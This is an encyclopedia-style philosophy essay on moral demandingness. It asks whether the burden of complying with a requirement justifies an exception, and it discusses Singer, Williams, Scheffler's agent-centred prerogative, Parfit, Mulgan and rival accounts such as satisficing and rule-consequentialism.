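# Whether the burden of a requirement justifies exceptions to it

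## Requirements, burdens and exceptions

Moral principles and laws require people to do some things and not to do others. Meeting these requirements is often a burden. A factory owner who obeys a safety law has to pay for guards on the machines, and a bystander who goes into a river after a stranger may drown. People who face such burdens sometimes claim that the burden entitles them to an exception to a requirement that would otherwise apply to them. Some of these claims seem hopeless, such as a man's claim that he may poison his rich uncle because he finds it hard to wait for the inheritance. Others seem sound. Most people think that the same man may decline to give a stranger one of his kidneys, even if the stranger will die without it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what separates such cases, mostly under the heading of "demandingness", meaning how much morality requires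 of people. Lawyers and clergy have dealt with the question for far longer and have written rules for it.

### What counts as a burden

A burden is what a person loses by complying with a requirement that binds them. It is usually measured in welfare, or how well the person's life goes. Money counts mainly for its effect on welfare, so a $1,000 bill is a greater burden for a cleaner than for a banker. David Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), allows for other measures. People can care about a project, a book or a political cause far more than its contribution to their welfare would warrant, and a rule that makes them drop it then burdens them more than their loss of welfare suggests. Sobel also limits which losses count. Someone might complain that a moral theory deprives him of all his property rights because it recognises none. His real complaint is that the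 theory is wrong about rights, and the size of his loss has little to do with it.

A requirement may also be burdensome because it is difficult. Take a heavy drinker who owes it to his children to stop. After some bad weeks he will be healthier and richer, so stopping involves no loss of welfare over his whole life, but it may be the hardest thing he ever does. McElwee (2022), in *Cost and psychological difficulty*, argues that psychological difficulty is a separate aspect of demandingness that can't be reduced to loss of welfare. Part of the argument is that difficulty would explain some common verdicts, such as that people are permitted to favour their short-term good over their long-term good. Loss of welfare explains that verdict badly, since a person who favours the short term usually ends up with less welfare. Van Ackeren (2018), in *How Morality Becomes Demanding*, defends the older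 view that difficulty adds to a burden only insofar as it leads to further losses. The two views agree about most cases, because hard things also tend to be unpleasant or slow. They disagree about people like the drinker, whose burden is heavy on McElwee's account but slight on van Ackeren's.

A requirement can also take away options. Thomas Hurka (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, describes a person choosing between two careers that would be equally good for her, though one would benefit others slightly more. Some philosophers hold that she may still choose the other, because the main course of her life is hers to determine. Samuel Scheffler, best known for proposing that people may give their own interests extra weight, calls the loss of such freedom "confinement" and counts it in addition to any loss of welfare. According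 to Sobel, Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, concluded that confinement should not be counted separately. Van Ackeren again takes a middle position, holding that confinement matters when it becomes burdensome, for instance when it rules out something the agent wants to do for his own well-being.

All of these are comparisons, so each needs a baseline. For welfare and money, the two obvious baselines are what the person has now and what she would have if the requirement did not bind her. They give different results for prohibitions. Suppose a dealer could make an extra $5,000 by lying about a used car's history. Honesty costs her nothing compared with what she has now, but $5,000 compared with what she would otherwise have had. Hurka counts forgone benefits of this kind among morality's demands, and that seems right, since otherwise no prohibition could burden anyone who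 merely hoped to gain by breaking it.

The choice of baseline matters more when the duty is to give. If losses are measured from what people have now, a rule that makes the rich give to the poor takes something from the rich, while the absence of the rule takes nothing from the poor. Thomas Nagel observed, in a remark Sobel quotes, that this asymmetry disappears if sacrifice is measured against the possible alternatives, because the poor then lose by the rule's absence just as the rich lose by its presence. Murphy concludes more harshly that the complaint about excessive demands amounts to little more than an affirmation of the status quo. This is a fair warning about some complaints of burden but not a fair verdict on all of them, since losing a kidney is a serious loss however wealth is distributed. A thief who must return a bicycle, by contrast, is worse off than he was yesterday, but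 hardly anyone would count that loss against his duty to return it.

Measuring difficulty requires deciding whose abilities to use as the baseline. In *On Being Difficult*, von Kriegstein proposes that one kind of difficulty is a low probability of success, and looks for a "moderately agent-neutral" measure, so that a marathon still counts as difficult even if one runner finds it easy. That suits the assessment of achievements, which is von Kriegstein's starting point. But when somebody asks for an exception, her own abilities seem more relevant. For example, a witness with a severe stammer bears a burden in court that the average witness does not. When the burden is a loss of options, the baseline is the options the person would have had without the requirement, and their worth matters more than their number.

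### Burdensome and impossible requirements

"Ought implies can" is the principle that a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. A bystander who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning man, so she needs no exception, though she may well have a duty to shout for help or throw a rope. A strong swimmer on the same bank can reach the man, so if he wants to stay out of the water, he must argue that the cold or the danger exempts him from the duty.

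In ordinary speech, people blur the difference between inability and burden. "I can't afford it" occasionally means that the account is empty, but more often means that the money would have to come out of something else. A firm with $1 million cannot pay for a $2 million repair, while a firm with $2.1 million can, though the repair may ruin it. Establishing inability settles the argument about that particular act, whereas a burden still has to be weighed against what other people stand to lose.

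There is no sharp border between difficulty and impossibility. If difficulty depends partly on the chance of success, a task can shift gradually from easy to hopeless, and it seems reasonable that a low chance of success removes a duty to succeed well before it removes a duty to try. Not everyone accepts without qualification that "ought" implies "can", either. A debtor who has gambled away the money cannot pay, but it sounds odd to say that he no longer ought to. It sounds odd because he caused his own inability, and the same complication arises when people bring a burden on themselves.

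### Five effects of a burden

When a person can comply with a requirement but would find it burdensome, the burden may be relevant to the requirement in at least five ways. People who protest that something was "too much to ask" often don't say which they mean.

1. The requirement already allows for the cost. Suppose the duty is to rescue people in danger when one can do so without serious risk to oneself. A walker who stays on the bank of a river in flood and telephones the fire brigade has met that duty in full.

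2. The cost outweighs the requirement and makes departure permissible. A man can save either himself or two strangers. The strangers' lives give him a strong reason to save them, strong enough to create a duty if it stood alone, but on a widely held view the loss of his own life outweighs it, and he does nothing wrong in saving himself.

3. The departure is wrong, but the agent has an excuse. A gang threatens to burn down a woman's house unless she gives false evidence, and she gives it. An innocent man goes to prison. She should not have lied, yet few people would blame her as they would blame someone who lied for money.

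4. An authority grants a dispensation, a release from the rule in one particular case. A university requires all students to sit an examination in June, and the dean lets a student whose father has just died sit it in September. Church law has an elaborate system of such releases.

5. The agent may depart but must compensate. A farmer whose cattle are in the path of a grass fire drives them to safety through a neighbour's standing wheat. She may do so, and she owes the neighbour for the wheat.

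These differences have practical consequences. A student who decides for herself to skip the June examination has broken the rule, however good her reasons, because only the dean can release her from it. The man who saves himself does not need anyone's permission. The farmer can make amends by paying, but the witness cannot make amends while the innocent man is still in prison. Her excuse is a reason not to think her a bad person, but it does not show that the lie was acceptable.

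### Aiding, not harming and the drowning child

Whether a burden justifies an exception depends largely on what the requirement is for. A duty to aid requires the agent to benefit other people, or to protect them from harm the agent did not cause. A duty not to harm prohibits inflicting harm, or a risk of it, on others. Duties to aid require the agent to give up time, money or, in the extreme case, an organ. Duties not to harm mostly require the agent to forgo what harming would have brought, and that loss can be as great as any. Sobel imagines Sally, who will die unless she gets one of Joe's two healthy kidneys. She may not kidnap him and take one, and few people find that prohibition too demanding, even though obeying it means she dies. Yet many would object to requiring Joe to give her one, although he could live a decent, if reduced, life with the other. The size of the burden alone cannot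 explain these reactions.

The debate about demandingness has mainly been about aid, and its best-known example comes from Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality." You pass a pond in which a child is drowning. You can wade in and pull the child out, and you will only get your clothes dirty. Almost everyone agrees that you must do it. Singer argues that giving money to famine relief is morally no different, because a person in a rich country can also save a life at modest cost. He concludes that giving is a duty and that someone who spends the money on herself does wrong.

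Critics have looked for the difference that Singer denies. Unlike the drowning child, famine victims are far away, you can't see which of them your donation saves, and millions of other people could help them. The pond is also a single emergency, whereas the need for famine relief does not end. Hurka describes a test that some of these critics use, in which you come across the drowning child on your way to make a donation that will save two lives and cannot wait. If rescue were simply one way of doing good among others, you should walk past the child. Many people think that would be wrong, which suggests that there is a separate duty of emergency rescue, stronger than the general duty to help. If so, the pond case does not show that the duty to give to charity is as strong as the duty to save the child.

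Singer recognises that the example is also limited because dirty clothes are a trivial loss. To show that people must give up nearly everything, he would have to start from a case in which somebody clearly must lose both legs to save the child, and there is no agreement about that. The pond example does establish a minimum. Garrett Cullity, in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, calls the chance to help a very needy person greatly with insignificant sacrifice perhaps the most obvious case of a required act of beneficence. He adds that this point is enough to raise the prospect of extreme demands, because so many people are in need and can so readily be helped from a distance.

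### The demandingness objection

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories that judge acts by their outcomes. In its standard form, the right act is always the one that produces the most good, with everyone's good counting equally. Taken literally, this forbids spending an evening watching television if you could do more good at the food bank, or working at the food bank if you could do still more by delivering medicine abroad. It also requires you to keep giving as long as each gift helps the recipient more than it hurts you, which may be until you are as badly off as the people you are helping. The theory leaves no room for supererogatory acts, which are good but not required, so a stranger who dies to save two others has only done her duty.

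The demandingness objection is the claim that a moral theory is mistaken because it requires too much of the people it applies to. In its simplest form, the argument is that the theory requires a person in certain circumstances to bear a burden that no one in those circumstances has a duty to bear, so the theory is false. Tim Mulgan's example, which Sobel repeats, is a person called Affluent, who has already given a good deal to charity and now buys expensive theatre tickets with money that could have relieved serious need. Consequentialists must condemn the purchase, and the objector finds that unreasonable.

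The objection that a moral theory demands too much is usually made against consequentialists, but it can also be made against W. D. Ross. He held that people have independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises, and that whenever none of these duties is at stake, they must do as much good as they can. Like ordinary morality, his view forbids killing one person to save two, but it is still very demanding.

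York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, distinguishes two ways in which a requirement can be too demanding. The burden may be too great relative to the reasons the agent has to bear it. For example, it would be absurd for someone to have to die so that everybody in the world could have a free latte, however large the total pleasure. Or the burden may exceed some fixed limit, whatever the reasons. York thinks that only the first kind of complaint can succeed. One of his examples is a village whose inhabitants have agreed to take turns keeping watch at night. A guard who sees attackers must blow a horn to wake the others, and the sound will draw the attackers to her. She may well die, but it seems that she must still blow it, since everyone is relying on her and she has slept safely on other nights because others took the same risk. Her obligation depends partly on her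 agreement, but the example still counts against any simple rule that a requirement lapses once the agent's life is in danger.

The objection concerns permission rather than excuse. Some consequentialists reply that a person who fails to do the most good acts wrongly but is not always to blame, for instance if she was following the rules that are best for her to follow. As Hurka notes, objectors can answer that this misses their point, because they claim that Affluent is permitted to buy the tickets, not merely that buying them can be forgiven. They can defend this claim by building a limit into the duty to aid, so that it never required so much, or by leaving the duty as it is and weighing the cost to the agent against it.

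Either way, the only burdens that count as demands in this debate are those that fall on the person whom the requirement binds. If a theory requires you to die to save two strangers, your death is a burden of complying with it. If a theory lets you live, the two strangers die, and their loss is greater, but the theory has not demanded anything of them. Burdens are restricted in this way because a requirement is addressed to someone, and the question is what may be asked of that person. The restriction also has a practical purpose. If the strangers' deaths counted in the same way, the total would always favour saving them, and the result would be something close to the consequentialism that the objection was meant to resist. Sobel thinks that the restriction assumes what the objector has to prove, a charge best judged together with the theories it threatens.

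The restriction fits a common pattern of judgement. Muñoz, in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, quotes a case from John Taurek in which either B loses an arm or C dies. If the choice is B's, he may keep his arm, but a third person choosing for them may not let C die to spare it. The possible losses are the same in both versions, but only in the first would the person choosing be the one to lose an arm.

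## The agent-centred prerogative

### Williams on integrity

In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams published a critique of utilitarianism that became one of the most influential early statements of the demandingness objection. He criticised "negative responsibility", the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent, including other people's acts, as for what they do. Williams imagined George, a chemist who strongly objects to chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If George declines, a keener chemist will take the job, so accepting it would slow the weapons' development. A utilitarian has to tell him to accept, and Williams thought this absurd. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, quotes Williams's complaint that such a demand cuts a man off from his own convictions and is "in the most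 literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

George's case is awkward for a discussion of burdens because, as Hurka observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George thinks that taking the job would be wrong, not merely that he may refuse it. Part of his complaint is therefore that utilitarianism permits too much. The objection that a theory demands too much can also be made without appealing to integrity. A theory that forbids every evening of television seems too demanding, even though nobody's identity depends on such an evening.

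Scheffler found it unclear which feature of utilitarianism Williams's objection was meant to target. On the most natural reading, Williams objects that utilitarianism treats a person's deepest projects as dispensable. But nearly every moral theory does that when enough is at stake. A composer has to leave her quartet if the house next door is on fire, and only an egoist would deny it. Scheffler therefore bases the objection on a mismatch between how people care about things and how consequentialism lets them act. People come to care about their children, their gardens and their work without first asking what these things are worth impartially, and they care about them far more than that worth would warrant. Consequentialism lets them act on these attachments only in strict proportion to the impartial value of doing so. Read this way, the objection applies to standard consequentialism in general,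 not just to utilitarianism, and it applies whether other people's schemes or an earthquake put the agent in a difficult position.

### Scheffler's rule

Scheffler's remedy is an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. Consequentialists could already justify some attention to oneself. Henry Sidgwick argued that people will often do more good by looking after themselves, because each person knows his own needs best and has the best opportunities to meet them. On that argument, a man may keep his money only as long as keeping it does the most good. Under Scheffler's prerogative, he may sometimes keep it even though he knows that it would do more good elsewhere.

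Scheffler rejects the idea of securing this freedom through a "protected zone", in which people would have to produce the best outcomes for, say, half of the time and could do whatever they liked for the other half. He thinks this is too weak because it makes each person alternate between perfect consequentialist and perfect egoist, whereas integrity requires a person's values and actions to fit together over a whole life. A mother would gain little from being allowed to put her children first only on alternate days. He also thinks it is too strong because it forbids nothing during the free half, so a man whose deepest wish is to hurt people could spend that time torturing them.

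He therefore limits the permission by what is at stake. In an essay from 1992, which the revised edition of the book reprints, Scheffler supposes that each agent may give her own interests M times more weight than anyone else's. She may then do the act she prefers, P, unless there is an alternative, A, that meets two conditions:

1. A would have a better outcome than P when everyone's interests count equally.
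2. The total net loss to others if she does P rather than A is more than M times her own net loss if she does A rather than P.

Suppose that M is 10. A woman would like to spend Saturday at home (P), but she could help to clear a flooded village (A), in which case she would lose 3 units of welfare. Multiplied by M, her loss counts as 30. She may therefore stay at home if the villagers would lose 25 units by her absence, even though going would do more good, but she must go if they would lose 40. In the first case she may still go, and doing so would be supererogatory.

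The rule never forbids the act with the best outcome, so Scheffler's theory contains a prerogative but no agent-centred restrictions. He calls theories of this kind "hybrid", and critics such as Shelly Kagan object that such theories would allow a nephew to kill for an inheritance. As a further limit, Scheffler suggests that people who have made a promise ordinarily give up the extra weight when their interests conflict with those of the person they promised.

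The rule multiplies the agent's loss, not her existing level of welfare. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, shows the problem with multiplying the level instead. Suppose one man will fall from 100 units of welfare to 50 if he does what is best, and another from 200 to 190. A rule that multiplied their levels of welfare would tend to give the second man the wider permission, although he is better off and would lose less.

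The rule also compares the preferred act with every better alternative, not just the best one. Mulgan illustrates this with a woman deciding how much to give to charity, with M set at 6.

| Option | Good produced | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything | 100 | 10 |
| Give most of it | 99 | 1 |
| Give nothing | 50 | 0 |

If she had to justify giving nothing only against giving everything, she could, because she would be forgoing 50 units of good to spare herself a burden of 10, a ratio of five. But she could produce 49 of those units by bearing a burden of 1, so she must give at least most of her money. She need not give more, since producing the last unit would add a burden of 9. A rule that required comparison only with the best option would let people do nothing because doing everything is too burdensome.

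Many real donations become more burdensome as the donor gives more. The first $100 that a comfortable household gives away would have bought a restaurant meal, and the last $100 would have bought its groceries. If each dollar does the same amount of good, the rule requires the donor to keep giving until the burden on her of giving the next dollar, multiplied by M, is as large as the good it would do. If each dollar were also equally burdensome, the rule would require her to give either all of her money or none of it.

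Scheffler calls the mathematical precision "wholly artificial" and does not say how large M is. Morality would remain very demanding if M were 2, but much less so if M were 100. He defends the general form by saying that common-sense morality already contains rough weightings of this kind. Anyone who thinks that people must make some sacrifices for strangers, but not every sacrifice that does more good than harm, has to say something about how much more their own interests may count.

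### Grounds for the permission

Someone might agree that the woman may stay at home and still want to know why this is permitted. Kagan, who thinks morality contains no such permission, has pressed this question especially hard.

Scheffler's own answer starts from human psychology. People can rank outcomes impartially, but each person also has a personal point of view, from which his own projects matter out of proportion to their impartial value. Scheffler thinks that an adequate moral theory should reflect this independence of the personal point of view, and that a prerogative does so. The psychological claim seems true, but it is less clear that morality should respond to it with a permission. A consequentialist could instead count the frustration of people's projects as bad and tell everyone to minimize it, which would sometimes mean giving up one's own projects for other people's. In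 a passage that Mulgan quotes, Scheffler claims only that the prerogative is a rational strategy "given one construal" of why personal independence matters.

Arguments from integrity also have trouble with small sacrifices. Lazar points out in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* that volunteering for a local charity one evening every weekend or so would hardly undermine anyone's life projects, yet many people think it is optional. Appeals to the limits of human motivation have the same weakness, because most people could bring themselves to volunteer. Scheffler's version is less vulnerable to this objection than Williams's, since people care disproportionately about their small pleasures as well as their life's work. But it's harder to believe that morality must make room for every attachment of that kind.

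Fiona Woollard appeals instead to people's authority over what belongs to them. She argues that if you had to hand over your time, your money or a kidney whenever someone else would benefit slightly more, these things would be no more yours than anyone else's. Her argument covers small sacrifices as well as large ones. It is most convincing about bodies and less convincing about money, because the critics of affluence deny that the rich are entitled to withhold so much of it. The argument also rules out only a duty to give whenever someone else would benefit slightly more. People who pay taxes still own what is left, so a requirement to give up a good deal may be compatible with ownership.

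Michael Slote and Seana Shiffrin base the permission on moral autonomy, the freedom to choose among a wide range of morally permissible options. If people always had to do the most good, a student choosing a career would usually have only one permissible choice. White (2017), in *The Centrality of One's Own Life*, doubts that this would make her unfree. She already rules out some careers because she sees no good reason to choose them, and nobody thinks she loses freedom by doing so. White argues that the same holds when she rules out careers for moral reasons. Other people may enforce a moral principle oppressively, but the principle itself constrains her only through her assent to it.

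White thinks that autonomy supports the permission in another way, because a strict duty of impartial beneficence would make people subject to the wills of others. He contrasts two models of justified self-concern. One is a "discount rate", which is roughly what Scheffler's M provides. The other is a division of responsibility, under which each person is responsible for making his own life go well. Suppose you are buying a cinema ticket and notice that a stranger in the queue has much less money than you. On the first model, her enjoyment of a free film is relevant to your decision, but you may give more weight to your popcorn. On the second, you need not consider her enjoyment, because her entertainment is not your responsibility. White's account of the cinema seems truer to how decent people think, but it fits the flooded village much less well. A division of responsibility needs some threshold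 above which a stranger's needs become your business, and it is hard to set that threshold without comparing her loss with your sacrifice, as Scheffler's rule does.

Frances Kamm and Lazar base the permission on moral status. Lazar argues that people matter unconditionally, not just to the extent that their interests are at stake. If a person had to accept a loss of X units of welfare whenever this would give somebody else X+1, that person would matter only as far as their welfare contributed to a total, as one of the "mere sites for the realisation of value". Lazar concludes that there can be no such duty. The permission is limited because other people have the same status and their welfare matters too, so each person must sometimes bear reasonable burdens for others. Lazar does not offer a formula for what is reasonable.

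Kagan objects that such grounds restate the intuition they are meant to support. He was criticising Slote, and the objection seems fair there, since the claim that people need several permissible options is very close to the claim that several options should be permissible. The same objection may apply to Lazar's argument. A consequentialist will say that a person matters fully when her welfare counts as much as everybody else's. "Mattering unconditionally" conflicts with this only if it already includes something like a right to refuse the trade. Lazar replies that there is nothing deeper to appeal to at this level, and that an account of moral status should be judged by how much it explains. His account also explains why it is wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to another, and how a sacrifice can go beyond duty. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it will persuade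 only people who already accept most of those verdicts.

Garrett Cullity tried to show that a morality without such permissions contradicts itself. He argued that if it is wrong for you to spend $1,000 on pleasures, it must be equally wrong for the people you help to spend your donation on pleasures, and you cannot have a duty to enable others to act wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Arneson replies that pleasures are good for those who enjoy them even if they ought not to have bought them. Because the recipients are poorer than you, they will get more out of the money, so donating it still produces more good than spending it on yourself.

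The permission may not need a deeper ground. Many people are more confident that the woman may spend her Saturday at home than they are in any theory about points of view or moral status. Kagan's own view may also fail to meet his standard. Scheffler notes that the rationale for the prerogative seems no less compelling than the rationale for consequentialism itself, and a demand that every moral principle be derived from something else would also count against the duty to do the most good.

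### Requiring and justifying reasons

Philosophers also disagree about how a burden on the agent counts against a duty. Joshua Gert introduced the distinction between requiring reasons, which tend to make an act obligatory, and justifying reasons, which tend only to make it permissible. A smell of gas in the kitchen, for example, requires you to do something. Being tired may justify leaving the dishes until the morning, but it hardly obliges you to leave them.

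Derek Parfit treated the agent's own good as a source of requiring reasons and weighed it directly against the impartial reason to do good. You must act on the stronger reason, and if neither is stronger, you may act on either. This view is simple, but it leaves people very little choice. If one unit of your own good weighs exactly as much as ten units of other people's, you may choose between one unit for yourself and ten for others. But you must help the others if they would get eleven, and yourself if they would get nine.

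Parfit avoided this result by denying that such reasons have precise weights. On his view, neither reason is stronger in a band of cases, though the two are not exactly equal, and within that band you may do as you like. He may be right that unlike reasons cannot be compared precisely. But Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert ask whether people would lose these permissions if reasons turned out to have precise weights, and it is hard to believe that they would. The woman may stay at home because going would be a burden to her, and that would still be true if someone could measure the burden exactly.

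A more serious difficulty arises outside the band. Suppose you can either give ten units of welfare to a stranger or keep nine for yourself. If your own good counts for much more than its impartial value, keeping the nine outweighs giving the ten, so giving becomes wrong. This is a problem because hardly anyone who objects to consequentialism's demands wants to forbid generosity.

Douglas Portmore and Elizabeth Harman keep the requiring reasons but distinguish what a person has most reason to do from what morality requires of her. In simplified form, Portmore's principle is that an act is morally permissible unless some alternative is both morally better and better all things considered. You may therefore give away the ten, since nothing else would be morally better, and you may also keep the nine, since giving is morally better but not better once your own interests count as well. Harman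 also permits both acts, but she holds that you ought, all things considered, to give away the ten. Keeping the nine is therefore a mistake, but one that morality permits because of the burden giving would place on you.

Both views use one of the reasons twice, first to settle what you have most reason to do and then to settle what morality allows, and it isn't clear what justifies this apart from the wish to get the right answers. They also imply that one of the two choices is irrational, the generous one for Portmore and the self-regarding one for Harman, though most people would say that neither is. Portmore has since revised his view so that reason applies first to long sequences of acts. You may volunteer at the food bank today and relax tomorrow, or the other way round, so either is a rational thing to do today. But someone who dies to save two strangers has no later days to restore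 the balance, and Portmore accepts that her sacrifice is irrational, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for a theory meant to make room for heroism.

Hurka and Shubert give each agent a permission to promote her own good, rather than a requiring reason to do so. They hold that permissions, like duties, can have weight. If your permission to promote one unit of your own good outweighs your duty to provide ten units for others, it also outweighs your duty to provide nine, eight or seven, so your range of choice is wide even if the weights are exact. Since you don't have to use a permission, you may always choose the generous act. Scheffler's prerogative works in much the same way, except that his M compares the agent's interests with other people's, while Hurka and Shubert's permission concerns only her own good.

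These views differ again when the agent wants to favour someone else at her own expense. Lazar describes two people who have been walking through a desert for hours. The larger one is more dehydrated, and the last of the water would do him more good, but he passes the bottle to his companion. This produces less welfare than drinking it himself, yet he seems to have done nothing wrong. Scheffler's ground for the prerogative is no help here, as Slote pointed out, because a point of view from which your own good matters more cannot explain why you may treat it as mattering less. The three kinds of view have the following implications for choices between ten units for one person and nine for the other:

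| View | Keeping nine instead of giving ten | Giving ten instead of keeping nine | Giving nine instead of keeping ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's direct weighing, outside the imprecise band | Required | Wrong | Wrong |
| Portmore and Harman | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible, if the agent's own good gives her no moral reasons |
| Hurka and Shubert | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible, with a second permission not to promote one's own good |

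The condition that Portmore and Harman need is controversial. In *Accommodating Options*, Lazar imagines that two people find some manna that would bring the first 100 units of happiness and the second 10. If the first person's happiness gives him no moral reason to take the manna, leaving it for the other would be morally better, and he can take it only by exercising a kind of right to be selfish. Lazar thinks instead that it is morally best for an unclaimed good to go to whoever would benefit most. Hurka and Shubert can agree, because their view lets a person's own good count in the impartial duty like anyone else's.

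Hurka and Shubert's view therefore permits both self-preference and self-sacrifice with the fewest awkward assumptions, but it leaves a gap in their account of prudence. If people have only a permission to look after themselves, a man who lazily lets his teeth rot doesn't go against any prudential reason. They could say that he neglects his impartial duty to promote everyone's good, including his own, but that would make him immoral when he seems merely foolish. This gap doesn't affect what they say about the sacrifices that people may refuse to make for others.

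### Constant and rising ratios

In Scheffler's formula, M has the same value whether the agent faces a headache or death. A number that suits both cases is hard to find. If M is 5, a person may refuse to put up with a headache unless doing so would spare others more than five times as much harm, which sounds reasonable. But she must also give up her life to save six people who would each lose as much as she would. If M is 30, she may keep her life in that case, but she may also leave thirty people with headaches to avoid having one herself. Helen Frowe has raised a general worry of this kind that any weight large enough for some cases will be too large for others.

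Kamm, Mulgan and Theron Pummer respond by letting the ratio rise with the size of the agent's loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may avoid a headache if the benefit to others is less than five times her loss, but may keep her legs or her life if the benefit is less than twenty or thirty times her loss. The rising ratio adds to the effect of diminishing returns. Losing her last $100 hurts a person more than losing her first, but a welfare measure already reflects that. With a rising ratio, each unit of a larger welfare loss also gets more weight.

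Mulgan gives an example whose verdicts no constant M can reproduce. An agent can produce 50 units of good at no cost, 75 at a cost of 10, or 100 at a cost of 17. The first ten units of cost count double, and any further units count fivefold. Moving from 50 to 75 adds 25 units of good at a weighted cost of 20, so she must produce at least 75. Moving from 75 to 100 adds another 25, but the additional 7 units of cost count as 35, so she may stop at 75. With a constant M, she must take the first step only if M is below 2.5. The additional 7 units of cost then count for less than 17.5, so she must take the second step too.

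Mulgan's main argument against a constant M concerns Affluent, the moderately generous theatre-goer, who he now supposes has a duty to give a tenth of her income to Oxfam. She hears a rumour that Oxfam's work has become ten times as effective. If the rumour is true, a constant M requires her to keep giving until the next dollar is worth ten times as much to her as the last dollar she previously had to give. If Oxfam has instead become a tenth as effective, she may keep things that are only a tenth as valuable to her. Mulgan finds these swings excessive. With a rising ratio, good news about Oxfam still increases what she must give up, but by less than a factor of ten, because more valuable things count for more per unit. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (Mulgan 1997) proposes a non-proportional prerogative of this kind as an improvement on Scheffler's.

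The Oxfam case is not decisive. If Affluent's next dollar would save ten children instead of just one, we could reasonably think that she should sacrifice much more, perhaps even ten times as much. Mulgan agrees that she should give more and objects only to the strict proportion, so the disagreement is about how fast the demand should grow. He also allows that defenders can replace a schedule of weights that gives an implausible answer in some case. This makes the approach hard to refute, but it also means that the weights are fitted to our intuitions about cases and do little to explain them. An appeal to integrity might partly explain them, since losing both legs may threaten someone's way of life and a headache does not. But even a well-chosen schedule applies to one choice at a time, so it does not by itself limit a long run of small sacrifices.

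A rising ratio also does not settle whether some sacrifices can never be required. Death by torture is the usual candidate, and Scheffler leaves the question open. As long as M is finite, any sacrifice can be required if there are enough beneficiaries. Worse, the rule adds up other people's losses regardless of how much each of them has at stake. Dying so that everyone can have a free latte, an example York rightly treats as absurd, would become a duty if there were enough coffee drinkers. An absolute limit on sacrifice would avoid this, but it would also free a person from any duty to die for a million others. It seems better to deny that trivial benefits can add up to outweigh a life, which leaves open whether enough lives could.

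Lazar argues that a person could be required to give up her life to save enough others. Most philosophers who reject consequentialism still accept that one person may be killed to save a large enough number. If that many lives can justify killing someone else, it would be strange if no number could require a person to sacrifice herself. The argument assumes that a consideration strong enough to justify almost anything must also be able to require something. Gert's distinction between justifying and requiring strength leaves room to deny this, but it would be odd for a reason to have unlimited strength of one kind and none of the other. Death by torture may still seem different, because hardly anyone could choose it and go through with it. But that concerns what people are able to do, or whether to blame them for refusing, and does not show that their own suffering outweighs any number of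 lives.

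## Rival accounts: a weaker duty, or no limit on sacrifice

Scheffler's prerogative leaves the duty to do good at full strength but lets agents weigh their own losses against it. Other philosophers weaken the duty itself, so that it requires less. The most drastic option is to drop the duty to aid altogether, as Jan Narveson's libertarian view does. It includes only duties not to harm or interfere with others, so a man may let a child drown to keep his socks dry. Most philosophers who want a weaker duty keep some duty to aid.

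### Satisficing and imperfect duties

In the 1980s Michael Slote proposed a satisficing form of consequentialism, which requires people to produce a good enough outcome, but not necessarily the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". An outcome may be good enough in absolute terms, because nearly everyone in it has a decent life. Someone who lives among contented people would then have no duty to make them happier still. Or an outcome may be good enough relative to what the agent could have achieved. If the threshold is two thirds of the greatest possible improvement, for instance, a woman who could raise $9,000 for a hospital may stop at $6,000.

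Neither standard depends on what the agent loses, so satisficing can require too little or too much. Suppose a ferry is sinking near a quay, and a man can press one button to lower a small net, which will save four passengers, or another to lower a large net, which will save six. Four is two thirds of six, so under the two-thirds standard he may choose the small net and let two people drown, even though he would lose nothing by saving them. Now suppose there are no nets, and he can save the passengers only by swimming out and dying in the attempt. The standard still requires him to save most of them, and so to give up his life.

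Immanuel Kant regarded beneficence as an imperfect duty. A perfect duty, such as the duty to repay a loan, specifies exactly what a person must do. An imperfect duty requires her to adopt an end, in this case other people's happiness, but leaves her some latitude about when and how far to pursue it. She may do nothing for anyone this evening if she does a reasonable amount over time. This improves on a rule that requires two thirds of the possible good on every occasion. But the latitude also seems to permit some refusals that are plainly wrong. A retired nurse who has spent years helping refugees could walk past a drowning child on the grounds that she has already done enough.

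Some defenders of imperfect duties, such as Robert Noggle and Karen Stohr, reply that someone who refuses to help when it would be almost no burden to her has not really adopted the end of beneficence. That seems right about the nurse. But it also implies that when people may refuse, they may do so because helping would be a considerable burden, so the burden is being weighed after all. Latitude also does little for someone who has no easy way to help. If a man in a besieged city can help his neighbours only by crossing a street under fire, being free to choose the day does not make his duty much lighter.

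### Rules that people can learn

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker defends a form of rule-consequentialism. On his view, an act is right if it conforms to the set of rules that would have the best consequences over time if a large majority of people, say 90%, internalised them. People internalise a rule when they accept it so thoroughly that their conscience enforces it. The consequences include the effort of getting each new generation to internalise the rules.

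An example with invented numbers shows how this lowers the demands. Suppose a rule of giving away a tenth of one's income would do 100 units of good, minus 10 for the burden of teaching it. A rule of giving away half would do 160 units of good, minus 90 for the schooling, guilt and resentment involved. The milder rule is better, with a net 90 units against 70. The best rules would probably also let you refuse to give up your life to save two strangers, because getting most people to accept anything stricter would take vast resources.

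How far the demands would fall is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a strict rule that people obey 30% of the time might have better consequences than a mild one that they obey 80% of the time. It easily could. If the strict rule asks for 30% of income and the mild one for 10%, the strict rule raises 9% of total income and the mild one 8%. The theory also gives a strange reason for the limit, because it counts the donor's burden only as one item in the general total. If schools discovered a cheap and painless way of making children extremely generous, giving half might turn out to be the best rule, even though it would leave each donor just as poor as it would have before the discovery.

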